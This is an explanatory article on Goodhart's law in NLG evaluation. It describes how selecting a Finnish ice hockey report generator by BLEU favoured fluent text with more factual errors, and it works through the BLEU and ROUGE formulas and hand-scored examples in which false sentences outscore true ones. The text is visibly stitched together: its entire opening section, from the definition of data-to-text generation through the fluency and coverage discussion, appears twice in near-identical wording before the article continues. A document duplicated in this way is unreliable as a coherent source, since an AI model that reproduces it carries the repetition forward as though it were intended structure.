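# How tuning text generators for BLEU can produce more factual mistakes

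## What is being tuned, and what is Goodhart's law?

Data-to-text generation automatically turns structured records into prose, such as a table of temperatures into a weather forecast or a match's statistics into a report. It belongs to natural language generation (NLG), a field that also covers machine translation and summarisation. Older systems fill in sentence templates written by people. Newer ones are neural networks that learn from examples, and their developers must choose many settings before training. Developers usually try many combinations and keep the one whose output gets the best automatic score. For years that score was often BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a text shares with one written by a person.

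BLEU is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the quality the developer wants. Readers of a match report want the correct scorers and result, but BLEU doesn't directly measure whether either is correct. In 2019 a Finnish team noticed that the higher-BLEU settings of its ice hockey report generator produced more fluent text with more factual mistakes. Economists call the general worry Goodhart's law, but it is hard to understand without knowing roughly what the developers were adjusting.

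### From a game record to a sentence

*Template-free Data-to-Text Generation of Finnish Sports News* (Kanerva, Rönnqvist and colleagues, 2019) describes a small system that works from official game statistics, which list goals, penalties, saves and the end result. One program picks the events worth mentioning, and a second, the text generator, turns each event into roughly one sentence.

Its input is a row of features, such as the type of event, teams and score, each between a pair of tags that name the feature. One record describes a 4–0 win by the team Blues over the team Ässät. The matching sentence begins "Blues vei voiton Ässistä maalein 4–0" (literally "Blues took a win from Ässät with goals 4–0") and then gives the score of each period. A human-written text like this, used as the model answer for a record, is called a reference text.

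The network writes one word at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary and to copying a word from the input, which helps with surnames that never occurred in training. The program adds a likely word to the sentence, computes the probabilities again, and repeats this until the sentence is complete. Kanerva and colleagues had the network write a short, a medium and a long version of each event and kept the one with the highest average confidence. No step compares the finished sentence with the record.

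### Training, hyperparameters and model selection

Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities. For a record $x$ with a reference text of words $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the standard training loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x).$$

The loss is low when the network assigns high probability to the words the journalist used. After each small batch of examples, the training program computes the gradient, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the loss fastest, and adjusts them slightly in that direction.

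A hyperparameter is a setting that the developer chooses and training does not change. The learning rate controls how much the weights change at each training step. Dropout is the share of the network's internal signals that training switches off at random to keep the network from memorising its examples. Beam size is the number of unfinished sentences that the program keeps as candidates when generating text after training. The final hockey generator had a learning rate of 0.0005 and a dropout of 0.3, and it trained on batches of 32 examples for at most 8,000 steps, or about 40 passes through the data.

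During training, the software saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. The last checkpoint is not always the best, since a network that has gone over the same examples too often can get worse on new ones. A developer who tries thirty hyperparameter settings and saves ten checkpoints for each therefore has a candidate pool of 300 models. Model selection means choosing one hyperparameter setting or checkpoint from the pool by comparing results on held-out data, which are examples not used in training.

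Kanerva and colleagues used 80% of their games for training, 10% as a validation set and 10% as a test set. The validation set is for choosing between models, and the test set is for reporting the final score. The test set has to be separate because the model that wins a large comparison usually got part of its score through luck with the particular examples.

Trying every combination of settings is expensive when each trial means training a network. In their first experiments Kanerva and colleagues therefore used RBFOpt, a software library for black-box search. "Black box" means that the search needs only the settings that go in and the score that comes out, and no knowledge of how one leads to the other. It runs like this:

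1. The search program proposes a setting, say a learning rate of 0.001 with a dropout of 0.2.
2. The developer's script trains a model with that setting.
3. The model writes a text for every record in the validation set, and the script computes the score, here BLEU.
4. The search program fits a smooth surface through all the scores so far and uses it to propose another setting, either where the surface is high or where it has few points to go on.
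5. When the time or money runs out, the developer keeps the setting with the highest score.

### BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) was introduced in 2002 to evaluate machine translation. Human evaluation was slow and expensive, and developers wanted a quick way to tell whether a change to their system had helped. BLEU compares the system's translation with one or more professional translations of the same text. Its inventors intended matches of single words to reflect whether the translation conveyed the content, and matches of longer word sequences to reflect fluency.

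A sequence of $n$ words is an n-gram. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, BLEU takes the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference text:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count}_{\text{output}}(g),\ \text{count}_{\text{reference}}(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} \text{count}_{\text{output}}(g)}$$

The minimum in the numerator is the "clipping". Without it the output "Blues Blues Blues Blues" would have a perfect single-word precision against any reference that contains the word once. With it, the precision is 1/4. The score is then the geometric mean of the four precisions times a brevity penalty:

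$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ is the length of the reference. The penalty is necessary because precision alone would favour very short outputs containing only safe words. The counts are normally totalled over the whole set of texts, not for each sentence.

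One sentence can show the arithmetic, though. Suppose the reference is "Blues took a win from Ässät with goals 4–0" (nine words, if 4–0 counts as one) and a generator leaves out only "with goals", writing "Blues took a win from Ässät 4–0" (seven words). All seven single words match, as do 5 of 6 pairs, 4 of 5 triples and 3 of 4 quadruples. The product of these precisions is 0.5, and its fourth root is 0.84. The brevity penalty is $e^{1-9/7}$, or 0.75, which gives a BLEU of about 0.63. Many papers would report this as 63.

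A BLEU score also depends heavily on the number of references. Kanerva and colleagues tested their network on a public set of restaurant descriptions with about eight references per record. The network scored 67.6 when they compared each output with all its references at once, and 31.9 when they compared it with each reference separately. So scores are comparable only on the same data with the same references, as they are in model selection.

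ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) is a family of word-overlap scores that researchers use mainly to evaluate summaries. Its basic versions measure how much of the reference's wording appears in the output, whereas BLEU measures how much of the output's wording appears in the reference.

By 2010, the field expected translation papers to report BLEU and summarisation papers to report ROUGE, according to Reiter's *NLG Evaluation* (2026). This convention has weakened but persists. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found BLEU in 88.6% of translation papers from 2020 and 61.8% of those from 2025, when COMET, a newer score computed by a neural network, appeared in 39.0%. ROUGE remained one of the two dominant scores in summarisation. Both scores are also common in medicine,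 where *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025) found ROUGE in 74 of 113 studies and BLEU in 60.

These surveys count how often papers report each score, not how often developers use it to choose a checkpoint, which could be more or less common. A team that will report BLEU on the test set has a reason to select by BLEU on the validation set, but it may also select by the training loss, which requires no extra computation. Both scores may also be used less in future, because, as Reiter points out, large language models sometimes write better than the people who wrote the references, and similarity to the reference is then a poor measure of quality.

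### Fluency, factual consistency and coverage

Researchers often don't state what BLEU is supposed to be a proxy for. Yang and colleagues checked 50 papers by hand and found that authors stated which quality BLEU measured in only 12% of the cases where they used it. Some of those who did named coherence, while others named relevance or the retention of content.

Three qualities of a text written from records matter most here. Fluency is how natural and grammatical the text is. Factual consistency, or faithfulness, is how fully the input supports the output. Coverage is how much of the relevant input the output mentions. A factual error is a statement that the input contradicts or does not support, unless a study defines the term differently.

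One record in the hockey data lists a goal by Essi Hallvar of Blues at 27.03, which made the score 1–1. Here are four invented sentences about it:

| Sentence | Fluent? | Consistent with the record? | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essi Hallvar tied the game at 1–1 for Blues at 27.03. | Yes | Yes | Full |
| Essi Hallvar scored for Blues. | Yes | Yes | No time, no score |
| Essi Hallvar put Blues 2–1 ahead at 27.03. | Yes | No | All but the correct score |
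| Goal Blues Hallvar 1–1 tying at 27.03 was. | No | Yes | Full |

Consistency is also different from truth. A sentence that calls Blues "the team from Espoo" is true, but the record does not mention the town, so it counts as a factual error in the sense above. The definition is strict because a generator cannot check facts that it adds from outside its input, and the next one it adds may be false.

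The qualities often go together in practice, which is probably why a single number seemed good enough. For *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) asked crowdworkers to rate restaurant and hotel descriptions from three generators for informativeness, naturalness and overall quality. The three ratings correlated strongly, most of all naturalness and quality (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). For individual sentences, no automatic score correlated even moderately with any of the ratings, and the best result for a word-overlap score was 0.30.

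Novikova and colleagues did find that automatic scores were a reasonable guide when averaged over a whole system. This is the best argument for selecting models by BLEU, because selection compares averages over a whole validation set. I would not rely on it too heavily for factual mistakes, though.

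## What is being tuned, and what is Goodhart's law?

Data-to-text generation automatically turns structured records into prose, such as a table of temperatures into a weather forecast or a game's statistics into a match report. It is part of natural language generation (NLG), which also includes machine translation and summarisation. Older systems fill gaps in human-written sentence templates. Newer ones are neural networks that learn from examples, and their developers must choose many settings before training. They usually try many combinations and keep the one whose output gets the best automatic score. For years that score was often BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a text shares with a human-written one.

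BLEU is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the quality the developer wants. Readers of a match report want the right scorers and the right result, and BLEU measures neither directly. In 2019 a Finnish team noticed that settings with higher BLEU scores made its ice hockey report generator write more fluent text with more factual mistakes. Goodhart's law is the general worry that a measure becomes a worse guide once people aim at it.

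### From a game record to a sentence

*Template-free Data-to-Text Generation of Finnish Sports News* (Kanerva, Rönnqvist and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that writes news from official game statistics, which list goals, penalties, saves and the final result. One program selects the events worth mentioning, and a second, the text generator, writes roughly one sentence about each.

Its input is a row of features, such as the type of event, the teams and the score, each between a pair of tags that name the feature. One record in the data describes a 4–0 win by the team Blues over the team Ässät. The matching text is "Blues vei voiton Ässistä maalein 4–0" (literally "Blues took a win from Ässät with goals 4–0"), followed by the score of each period. A human-written text that serves as the model answer for a record is called a reference text.

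The network generates a sentence one word at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary and to copying a word from the input, which helps with surnames that never occurred in training. The program adds a likely word and repeats this step until the sentence is complete. Kanerva and colleagues used the network to generate a short, a medium and a long description of each event, then kept the one with the highest average confidence. No step compares the finished sentence with the record.

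### Training, hyperparameters and model selection

Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities. For a record $x$ with a reference text of words $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the standard training loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x).$$

The loss is low when the network gives high probability to the words the journalist used. After each small batch of examples, the training program computes the gradient, which shows how to change the weights so that the loss falls fastest, and moves the weights slightly in that direction.

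A hyperparameter is a setting that the developer chooses and training does not change. The learning rate, for instance, controls how far the weights move at each step. Dropout is the share of the network's internal signals that training switches off at random to keep the network from simply memorising its examples. Beam size is the number of unfinished sentences that the program keeps as candidates at once when the network writes, after training. The final hockey generator had a learning rate of 0.0005 and a dropout of 0.3, and it trained on batches of 32 examples for at most 8,000 steps, or about 40 passes through the data.

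During training, the software saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. The last checkpoint is not always the best, because a network that has gone over the same examples too often can get worse on new ones. So a developer who tries thirty settings and saves ten checkpoints for each has a candidate pool of 300 models. Model selection means choosing one hyperparameter setting or checkpoint from this pool by comparing results on held-out data, which are examples not used in training.

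Kanerva and colleagues used 80% of their games for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The validation set is used to choose between models, and the test set to measure the chosen model's final score. The two must be separate because the model that wins a large comparison usually scores well partly by luck on those particular examples.

Trying every combination of settings is expensive when each trial means training a network. In their first experiments Kanerva and colleagues therefore used RBFOpt, a software library for black-box search. "Black box" means that the search needs only the settings that go in and the score that comes out, and no knowledge of how one leads to the other. It runs like this:

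1. The search program proposes a setting, say a learning rate of 0.001 with a dropout of 0.2.
2. The developer's script trains a model with that setting.
3. The model writes a text for every record in the validation set, and the script computes the score, here BLEU.
4. The search program fits a smooth surface through all the scores so far and uses it to propose another setting, either where the surface is high or where it has few points to go on.
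5. When the time or money runs out, the developer keeps the setting with the highest score.

### BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU, short for Bilingual Evaluation Understudy, was introduced in 2002 for machine translation. Human judges were slow and expensive, and developers wanted a quick way to tell whether a change to their system had helped. BLEU compares the system's translation with one or more professional translations of the same text. Its inventors meant matches of single words to reflect whether the translation conveyed the content, and matches of longer word sequences to reflect fluency.

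A sequence of $n$ words is an n-gram. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, BLEU takes the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference text:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count}_{\text{output}}(g),\ \text{count}_{\text{reference}}(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} \text{count}_{\text{output}}(g)}$$

The minimum in the numerator is the "clipping". Without it the output "Blues Blues Blues Blues" would have a perfect single-word precision against any reference that contains the word once. With it, the precision is 1/4. The score is then the geometric mean of the four precisions times a brevity penalty:

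$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ is the length of the reference. The penalty is needed because precision alone would favour very short outputs that contain only safe words. The counts are normally taken over a whole set of texts rather than one sentence.

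A single sentence can still show the arithmetic. Suppose the reference is "Blues took a win from Ässät with goals 4–0", which has nine words if 4–0 counts as one. A generator omits only "with goals" and writes "Blues took a win from Ässät 4–0", which has seven. All seven single words match, as do 5 of 6 pairs, 4 of 5 triples and 3 of 4 quadruples. The product of these precisions is 0.5, and its fourth root is 0.84. The brevity penalty is $e^{1-9/7}$, or 0.75, so the BLEU score is about 0.63, which many papers would print as 63.

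A BLEU score also depends heavily on the number of references. Kanerva and colleagues tested their network on a public set of restaurant descriptions with about eight references per record. It scored 67.6 when they compared each output with all its references together and 31.9 when they compared it with each reference separately. So scores are comparable only when they use the same data and references, as they do in model selection.

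ROUGE, or Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, is a family of word-overlap scores that researchers use mainly to evaluate summaries. Its basic versions measure how much of the reference's wording appears in the output, whereas BLEU measures how much of the output's wording appears in the reference.

By 2010, the field expected translation papers to report BLEU and summarisation papers to report ROUGE, according to Reiter (2026) in *NLG Evaluation*. The convention has since weakened but remains common. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. BLEU appeared in 88.6% of the translation papers from 2020 and 61.8% of those from 2025, when COMET, a newer score computed by a neural network, had reached 39.0%. In summarisation, ROUGE remained one of the two dominant scores. Both scores are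 also common in medicine, where *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025) found ROUGE in 74 of 113 studies and BLEU in 60.

These two surveys count how often papers report each score, not how often developers use it to choose a checkpoint. The second number could be higher or lower. A team that will report BLEU on the test set has an obvious reason to select by BLEU on the validation set, but it may also select by the training loss, which takes less computation. Reiter points out that large language models sometimes write better than the people who wrote the references, and in those cases similarity to the reference is a poor sign of quality. Both scores may therefore be used less in future.

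### Fluency, factual consistency and coverage

It is often unclear what BLEU is a proxy for. Yang and colleagues checked 50 papers by hand and found a stated purpose for BLEU in only 12% of the cases where it appeared. Those purposes also differed, with one paper using BLEU to measure coherence and others using it to measure relevance or how much content was retained.

In text generated from structured records, fluency is how natural and grammatical the text is. Factual consistency, or faithfulness, is how fully the input supports what the output says. Coverage is how much of the relevant input the output mentions. A factual error is a statement that the input contradicts or does not support, unless a study defines it otherwise.

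One record in the hockey data lists a goal by Essi Hallvar of Blues at 27.03, which made the score 1–1. Here are four invented sentences about it:

| Sentence | Fluent? | Consistent with the record? | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essi Hallvar tied the game at 1–1 for Blues at 27.03. | Yes | Yes | Full |
| Essi Hallvar scored for Blues. | Yes | Yes | No time, no score |
| Essi Hallvar put Blues 2–1 ahead at 27.03. | Yes | No | All but the correct score |
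| Goal Blues Hallvar 1–1 tying at 27.03 was. | No | Yes | Full |

Consistency is also different from truth. A sentence that calls Blues "the team from Espoo" is true, but the record does not mention the town, so by the definition above the sentence contains a factual error. The definition is this strict because a generator that adds facts from outside its input cannot check them, and the next one it adds may be false.

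In practice the qualities often go together, which is probably why a single number seemed good enough. In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) asked crowdworkers to rate restaurant and hotel descriptions from three generators for informativeness, naturalness and overall quality. The three ratings correlated strongly with each other, most of all naturalness and quality (0.81, where 1 is a perfect correlation). For individual sentences, no automatic score correlated even moderately with any of the ratings, and the best result for a word-overlap score was 0.30.

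Novikova and colleagues did find the automatic scores a reasonable guide when averaged over a whole system. This supports selecting models by BLEU, because selection compares averages over a whole validation set. But the three generators in that study differed in their basic design, while the candidates in a hyperparameter search are versions of one network and may differ much less. Also, none of the study's three questions was about invented facts. The "informativeness" question was about whether the text gave all the useful information in the record, which is coverage.

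### Goodhart's law

The law comes from monetary policy. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog post written in the first person as the economist Charles Goodhart, describes how central banks began to set targets for the money supply in the early 1970s to control inflation. Each country picked, from several measures of the money supply, the one that had moved most steadily with incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked.

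Goodhart remarked on this at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, lists the paper "Problems of Monetary Management" as the first to refer to the law. As Goodhart (2006) repeats it, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The best-known version came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, traces it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about audits of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997).

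According to the blog text, Goodhart's original remark was a throwaway line based on limited observation. It is therefore a warning rather than a theorem, and cannot settle by itself whether BLEU misleads anyone. Tuning a text generator's dropout rate also differs from setting a target for banks or universities, which change their behaviour in response. It is more like the way the central banks chose their targets. They picked the measure with the best record out of several, and such a record is likely to be partly due to chance.

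Model selection does the same thing on a larger scale. If $\Lambda$ is the candidate pool and $V$ the validation set, the developer keeps

$$\hat{\lambda} = \arg\max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \text{BLEU}(\lambda, V).$$

Choosing models by BLEU is optimisation, even though nobody takes a gradient of BLEU. Training lowers the loss, and BLEU is computed only afterwards, for each finished model. The search then keeps the settings that raise BLEU, whether they do so through better content or smoother phrasing. A black-box optimiser also proposes new settings close to the ones that scored well. A separate test set can expose a BLEU score that was high by luck, but a model that scores well because it writes smooth sentences with wrong names in them will score well on the test set too. Whether selecting by BLEU makes the output less accurate therefore depends on how BLEU and factual mistakes are related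 among the candidate models.

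## What happened when a hockey report generator was tuned for BLEU?

The Finnish team worked at the University of Turku and wanted a generator that a news agency could use. Their eleven-page paper describes the BLEU problem in four sentences. The rest covers the training texts, the network and an evaluation by human editors, which help readers judge how strong the evidence in those four sentences is.

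### Cutting the articles down to the statistics

The Finnish News Agency STT had archived its ice hockey articles from 1994 to 2018 along with official game statistics. Kanerva and colleagues paired articles with games by date and team names, which gave 3,454 pairs. They checked 2,307 of these by hand and kept the 2,134 in which the article described the paired game.

The statistics for these games list 36,097 events. The team's annotator could match only 12,251 of them (34%) to a passage in an article, because journalists choose which events to report. They covered 54% of the goals but only 8% of the penalties.

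The articles also contained many details missing from the statistics. One report on a 4–0 win by Blues over HPK quotes both coaches, notes that a player was appearing in his first league game, and describes how a defender scored from his own rebound. The statistics for that goal include only the names, the time, the score and whether it came on a power play. In early experiments with unedited articles, the network learned to invent facts because it was trained on many reports with such details and had no way to learn when they were true.

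The annotator therefore spent about six weeks deleting whatever the statistics did not support and making the rest more neutral. For instance, the annotator replaced "slapshot" with a plainer word because the statistics do not record the type of shot. "Did not manage to score more than one goal" would become "scored one goal". When little of a sentence was left, the annotator sometimes added another fact from the statistics, such as the time of the goal, to keep the sentence close to its original shape. The corpus shrank from about 602,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks) to 85,000.

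Some outside information probably remained in the texts. Kanerva, Rönnqvist and colleagues indicate in *Dataset Card for GEM/turku_hockey_data2text*, a later description of the corpus, that editors kept what counted as world knowledge. Only one person edited each text.

### A network that can copy names

The hockey generator, which can copy words from its input, is a pointer-generator network. At each position in the sentence it computes an attention weight $a_i$ for every word $x_i$ in the record. These weights add up to 1. It also computes a number $g$ between 0 and 1 that divides the probability between the vocabulary and copying. In the usual form of this design, the probability that the next word is $w$ is

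$$P(w) = g\,P_{\text{vocab}}(w) + (1-g)\sum_{i:\,x_i = w} a_i.$$

Suppose the surname Hallvar never occurred in training, so its vocabulary probability is zero. If $g$ is 0.2 and the network puts 0.9 of its attention on "Hallvar" in the record, the name still gets a probability of 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

Copying can also introduce mistakes in names. The record of a goal may name the scorer and up to two players who assisted, and the formula does not match each surname to the right first name. Finnish names also take different endings depending on their role in the sentence. The network copied whole words and often left a name in its basic form where the grammar required a different ending.

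Kanerva and colleagues trained the network only on passages that describe a single event, which make up 82% of the total. They treated each event as a separate example, so the network received one goal at a time and never the whole game.

The journalists also varied which details they included. For example, they only sometimes named the player who assisted a goal. Either choice is correct, but BLEU penalises a generator that makes a different choice from the journalist. The team therefore labelled each training text as short, medium or long to show the network roughly how much detail to include. The labels don't specify which details the journalist chose, so some of the difference in BLEU between two settings may be unrelated to quality.

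### The tuning episode

In their initial experiments, Kanerva and colleagues used RBFOpt to search for the hyperparameters that gave the highest validation BLEU. They then read some of the texts the models had generated for the validation set. They write that the models with higher BLEU "result in more fluent text but generate more factual mistakes". In support, they cite a 2017 study of basketball summaries by Sam Wiseman and colleagues, who noted that BLEU tends to reward fluency. Kanerva's team ended up setting the hyperparameters by hand, aiming for "a good perceived balance between fluent and factually correct text".

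Kanerva and colleagues do not report which settings the search tried, how many there were or how much their BLEU scores differed. They give no count of mistakes for any of the BLEU-tuned models. It is also unclear how many texts they read and whether the readers knew each model's score. Knowing the scores could have influenced what they noticed.

The number of texts matters because small samples are noisy. Suppose two models each make a mistake in 15% of their sentences, roughly the rate of the final system, and someone reads fifty sentences from each. About a third of the time, the counts of sentences with mistakes will differ by four or more by chance. The team may have read far more than fifty.

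The higher-BLEU models may also have seemed less accurate for less worrying reasons. If they wrote more detailed sentences, they could have made more mistakes per sentence without being less reliable about each fact. A model that writes "Hallvar scored" can get only the scorer wrong, while one that adds the time, the period and the score can make four mistakes. Mistakes may also be easier to spot in fluent text, since it can be hard to tell what a garbled sentence means.

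It is also unclear which training texts the BLEU search used. Kanerva and colleagues use the phrase "initial experiments" for both the search and the work with unedited articles. They describe the search in a passage about training on the edited corpus, so it probably used the edited texts. But if some of the search used unedited articles, the higher-BLEU models may simply have been better at imitating journalists who wrote things the statistics don't contain. In that case, cleaner training texts might have fixed much of the problem without any change in how the team chose its settings.

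Still, the team's description of what they saw is credible. They had no obvious reason to want their automatic search to fail, since it is less work than tuning by hand, and they knew the data well. But they don't report how large the effect was, and they observed it in only one network on one corpus.

After setting the hyperparameters by hand, the team chose the final model by its "validation set performance". They didn't name the measure, so an automatic metric, possibly BLEU, may still have influenced which checkpoint they chose.

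### How accurate was the hand-tuned system?

The final system had a BLEU score of 19.67 on the test set, well below the 31.9 that the same kind of network reached on restaurant descriptions when scored against one reference at a time. Kanerva and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the hockey corpus, which is about 13% that of the restaurant corpus. When they trained on increasingly large portions of the hockey corpus, the scores were still rising at the end.

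For the human evaluation, the system wrote complete reports on 59 randomly chosen test games. The person who had edited the corpus then corrected the factual and grammatical mistakes in them. Of the 510 events in these reports, 78 (15.3%) contained a factual error, or about 1.3 per report.

| What the error was about | Number |
|---|---|
| Team or player name | 25 |
| Type of goal, or the score after it | 24 |
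| Time | 14 |
| Final score | 6 |
| Penalty | 5 |
| Assist | 2 |
| Power play | 2 |

The network reliably copied exact times, such as 39.54, but was less reliable when it put a time into words, as in "at the end of the second period". Its errors about goals also tended to occur in phrases such as "third goal", though it sometimes got the digits wrong too.

One published example is a report on a game that Blues won 3–2 against Ilves in overtime. In the team's literal English translation, the generated report begins "Ilves won Ilves on overtime 3-2". It then calls a goal by Essi Hallvar Blues' "only goal", although Blues scored three. The network was given only the record of that one goal, which may explain the mistake. A later sentence credits a goal to "Linda Rajahuhta", but Annina Rajahuhta scored it, assisted by a teammate whose first name was Linda. All of these sentences are easy to read,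 and a reader who hadn't seen the game would have no reason to doubt the last one.

The 15.3% figure applies only to the hand-tuned system. Without the same count for a BLEU-tuned model, it can't show whether tuning by hand reduced mistakes. A second evaluation of the same size would have been enough to detect a difference of roughly five percentage points or more.

Kanerva and colleagues also measured how much editing the reports needed. They used the word error rate, which is the number of words an editor inserts, deletes or replaces, divided by the length of the corrected text:

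$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{insertions} + \text{deletions} + \text{substitutions}}{\text{words in the corrected text}}$$

Correcting only facts and grammar gave a rate of 5.6%. Two STT journalists then edited the reports to professional standards, each taking about half of the games. One prepared drafts for a customer to edit further before publication, which gave a rate of 9.9%. The other prepared reports for direct publication in a news feed labelled as machine-generated, which gave a rate of 22.0%. Besides correcting mistakes, the journalists removed repetition, improved the flow and sometimes added important events that the system had missed. The stricter standard partly explains the higher rate, but the two journalists also worked on different games and may have had different habits.

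Kanerva and colleagues conclude from these figures that 75–90% of the generated text is usable as it stands. That is a reasonable estimate of how much typing an editor would save, but a poor measure of accuracy. Changing the second "Ilves" to another team counts as one substitution, the same as replacing a dull verb. The word error rate also leaves out the work of checking every sentence against the statistics to find the mistakes.

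### Later work on the same data

Kanerva and colleagues released the corpus and their model's source code, so other researchers could repeat the search and count the mistakes. In their dataset card, the team recommends checking generated reports by hand for factual mistakes but doesn't mention the BLEU tuning. The corpus later became part of GEM, a shared collection of text generation tasks. In *GEMv2*, Gehrmann, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) describe a simplified version in which each event is a separate example, which would make the search easier to repeat.

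An outside team, Meyer and Buys (2024), trained new models on the hockey data in *Triples-to-isiXhosa (T2X)*. They were mainly interested in isiXhosa, a South African language that, like Finnish, builds long words out of many small parts. For each type of network, they tried a range of hyperparameters and kept the setting with the best validation score on chrF++, which measures the overlap of short sequences of letters and words. On Finnish, their pointer-generator reached a BLEU score of 19.24, slightly below the 19.67 of the hand-tuned original. Their best model, a translation network they trained further on the hockey data, reached 22.36.

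The first of these results suggests that tuning by hand didn't lower the Turku team's BLEU score much. This evidence is weak because Meyer and Buys selected by a different score and split words into smaller pieces. They also evaluated the Finnish texts only with overlap scores, so we can't tell whether the model that scored 22.36 made more or fewer factual mistakes than the others.

Meyer and Buys did check the content for isiXhosa. Each record there is a triple of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (South Africa, leader, Cyril Ramaphosa). Their new network scored higher on BLEU than the pointer-generator, 20.0 to 18.9. It was also better at rendering the subjects, with a combined precision and recall score of 80.9 against 67.1. But it expressed the correct relation in only 70.6% of cases, against 75.4% for the pointer-generator. The relation figures come from a classifier that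 was right only 85% of the time on held-out texts, so the difference may not be real. The comparison is also between two network designs, so it doesn't show what would happen among different settings of the same network, which is what the Turku team compared.

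## Why can a false sentence score higher than a true one?

BLEU compares an output only with a reference text, not with the input data. A factual mistake lowers the score only because it breaks up word sequences that would otherwise match the reference. A harmless rewording often breaks up more of them, so a true sentence can score lower than a false one.

### One goal, scored by hand

Kanerva and colleagues print the statistics of the 4–0 win by Blues over HPK. They include a goal by Arttu Luttinen of Blues at 14.56, assisted by Jari Sailio, which made the score 1–0. Suppose the reference text for this goal is:

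"Luttinen put Blues ahead 1–0 in the first period at 14.56 ."

It has 12 tokens if "1–0" counts as one and the full stop as another. This sentence and the outputs below are invented. Their scores only illustrate the formula, because BLEU is meant for whole sets of texts.

The first output gives the goal to the wrong player: "Sailio put Blues ahead 1–0 in the first period at 14.56 ." Of its 12 tokens, 11 match. It has 11 pairs of neighbouring tokens, and only "Sailio put" is missing from the reference. In the same way, it loses one of its 10 triples and one of its 9 quadruples. It is as long as the reference, so there is no brevity penalty:

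$$\left(\frac{11}{12}\cdot\frac{10}{11}\cdot\frac{9}{10}\cdot\frac{8}{9}\right)^{1/4} = \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.90$$

The second output has the right scorer but reverses the score to "0–1". This token stands in the middle of the sentence, so it belongs to two pairs, three triples and four quadruples, and all of them fail to match:

$$\left(\frac{11}{12}\cdot\frac{9}{11}\cdot\frac{7}{10}\cdot\frac{5}{9}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.73$$

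The third output is true: "In the first period , at 14.56 , Luttinen scored the opening goal for Blues ." Nine of its 16 tokens match. The second "the" earns nothing, because the reference contains the word only once. Four pairs match ("in the", "the first", "first period" and "at 14.56"), along with two triples and the quadruple "in the first period". The output is longer than the reference, so again there is no brevity penalty:

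$$\left(\frac{9}{16}\cdot\frac{4}{15}\cdot\frac{2}{14}\cdot\frac{1}{13}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.20$$

Even this low score depends on ignoring capital letters, as the original version of BLEU does. If "In" and "in" counted as different words, no four-word sequence would match, and the score would be zero.

Two smaller rewordings complete the comparison:

| Change to the reference sentence | True? | BLEU |
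|---|---|---|
| "Sailio" for "Luttinen" | No | 0.90 |
| "edged" for "put" | Yes | 0.83 |
| "0–1" for "1–0" | No | 0.73 |
| "opening" for "first" | Yes | 0.73 |
| Whole sentence rephrased | Yes | 0.20 |

The sentence that names the wrong scorer gets a higher BLEU score than all three true sentences. Calling the first period the "opening" period lowers the BLEU score exactly as much as reversing the game's score does.

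### Why a wrong name costs so little

The reference sentence contains 42 n-grams of one to four tokens. The scorer's name, "Luttinen", is the first word and belongs to only four of them. The word "the" belongs to ten, so it affects the score more. BLEU gives every n-gram of the same length the same weight, whatever it is about, so a word's influence depends on its position. The same wrong name would lower the score more in the middle of the sentence than at the start.

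In 2006, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn criticised this equal weighting in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*. They pointed out that leaving out a content word lowers the score no more than leaving out a function word such as "the", and that if a word doesn't match, it makes no difference what the word is. One of their example translations contains "when" and "taken", which appear in none of the references. Replacing these words with "black" and "helicopters" would leave the score unchanged.

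One real example comes from a 2005 evaluation of Arabic translation. In the reference translation, Iran had announced that its minister Kharazi would boycott a conference. One system's translation never made clear that Kharazi would not attend, and two judges gave it 3 and 2 out of 5 for how much of the meaning it conveyed. Another system's translation, which included the fact that Kharazi "will not attend", got 5 and 4. The worse translation matched 27 single words and 10 four-word sequences in the reference, while the better one matched 24 and 12. The two were about equal by BLEU's measure, partly because "will not attend" gets no credit when the reference has "would boycott".

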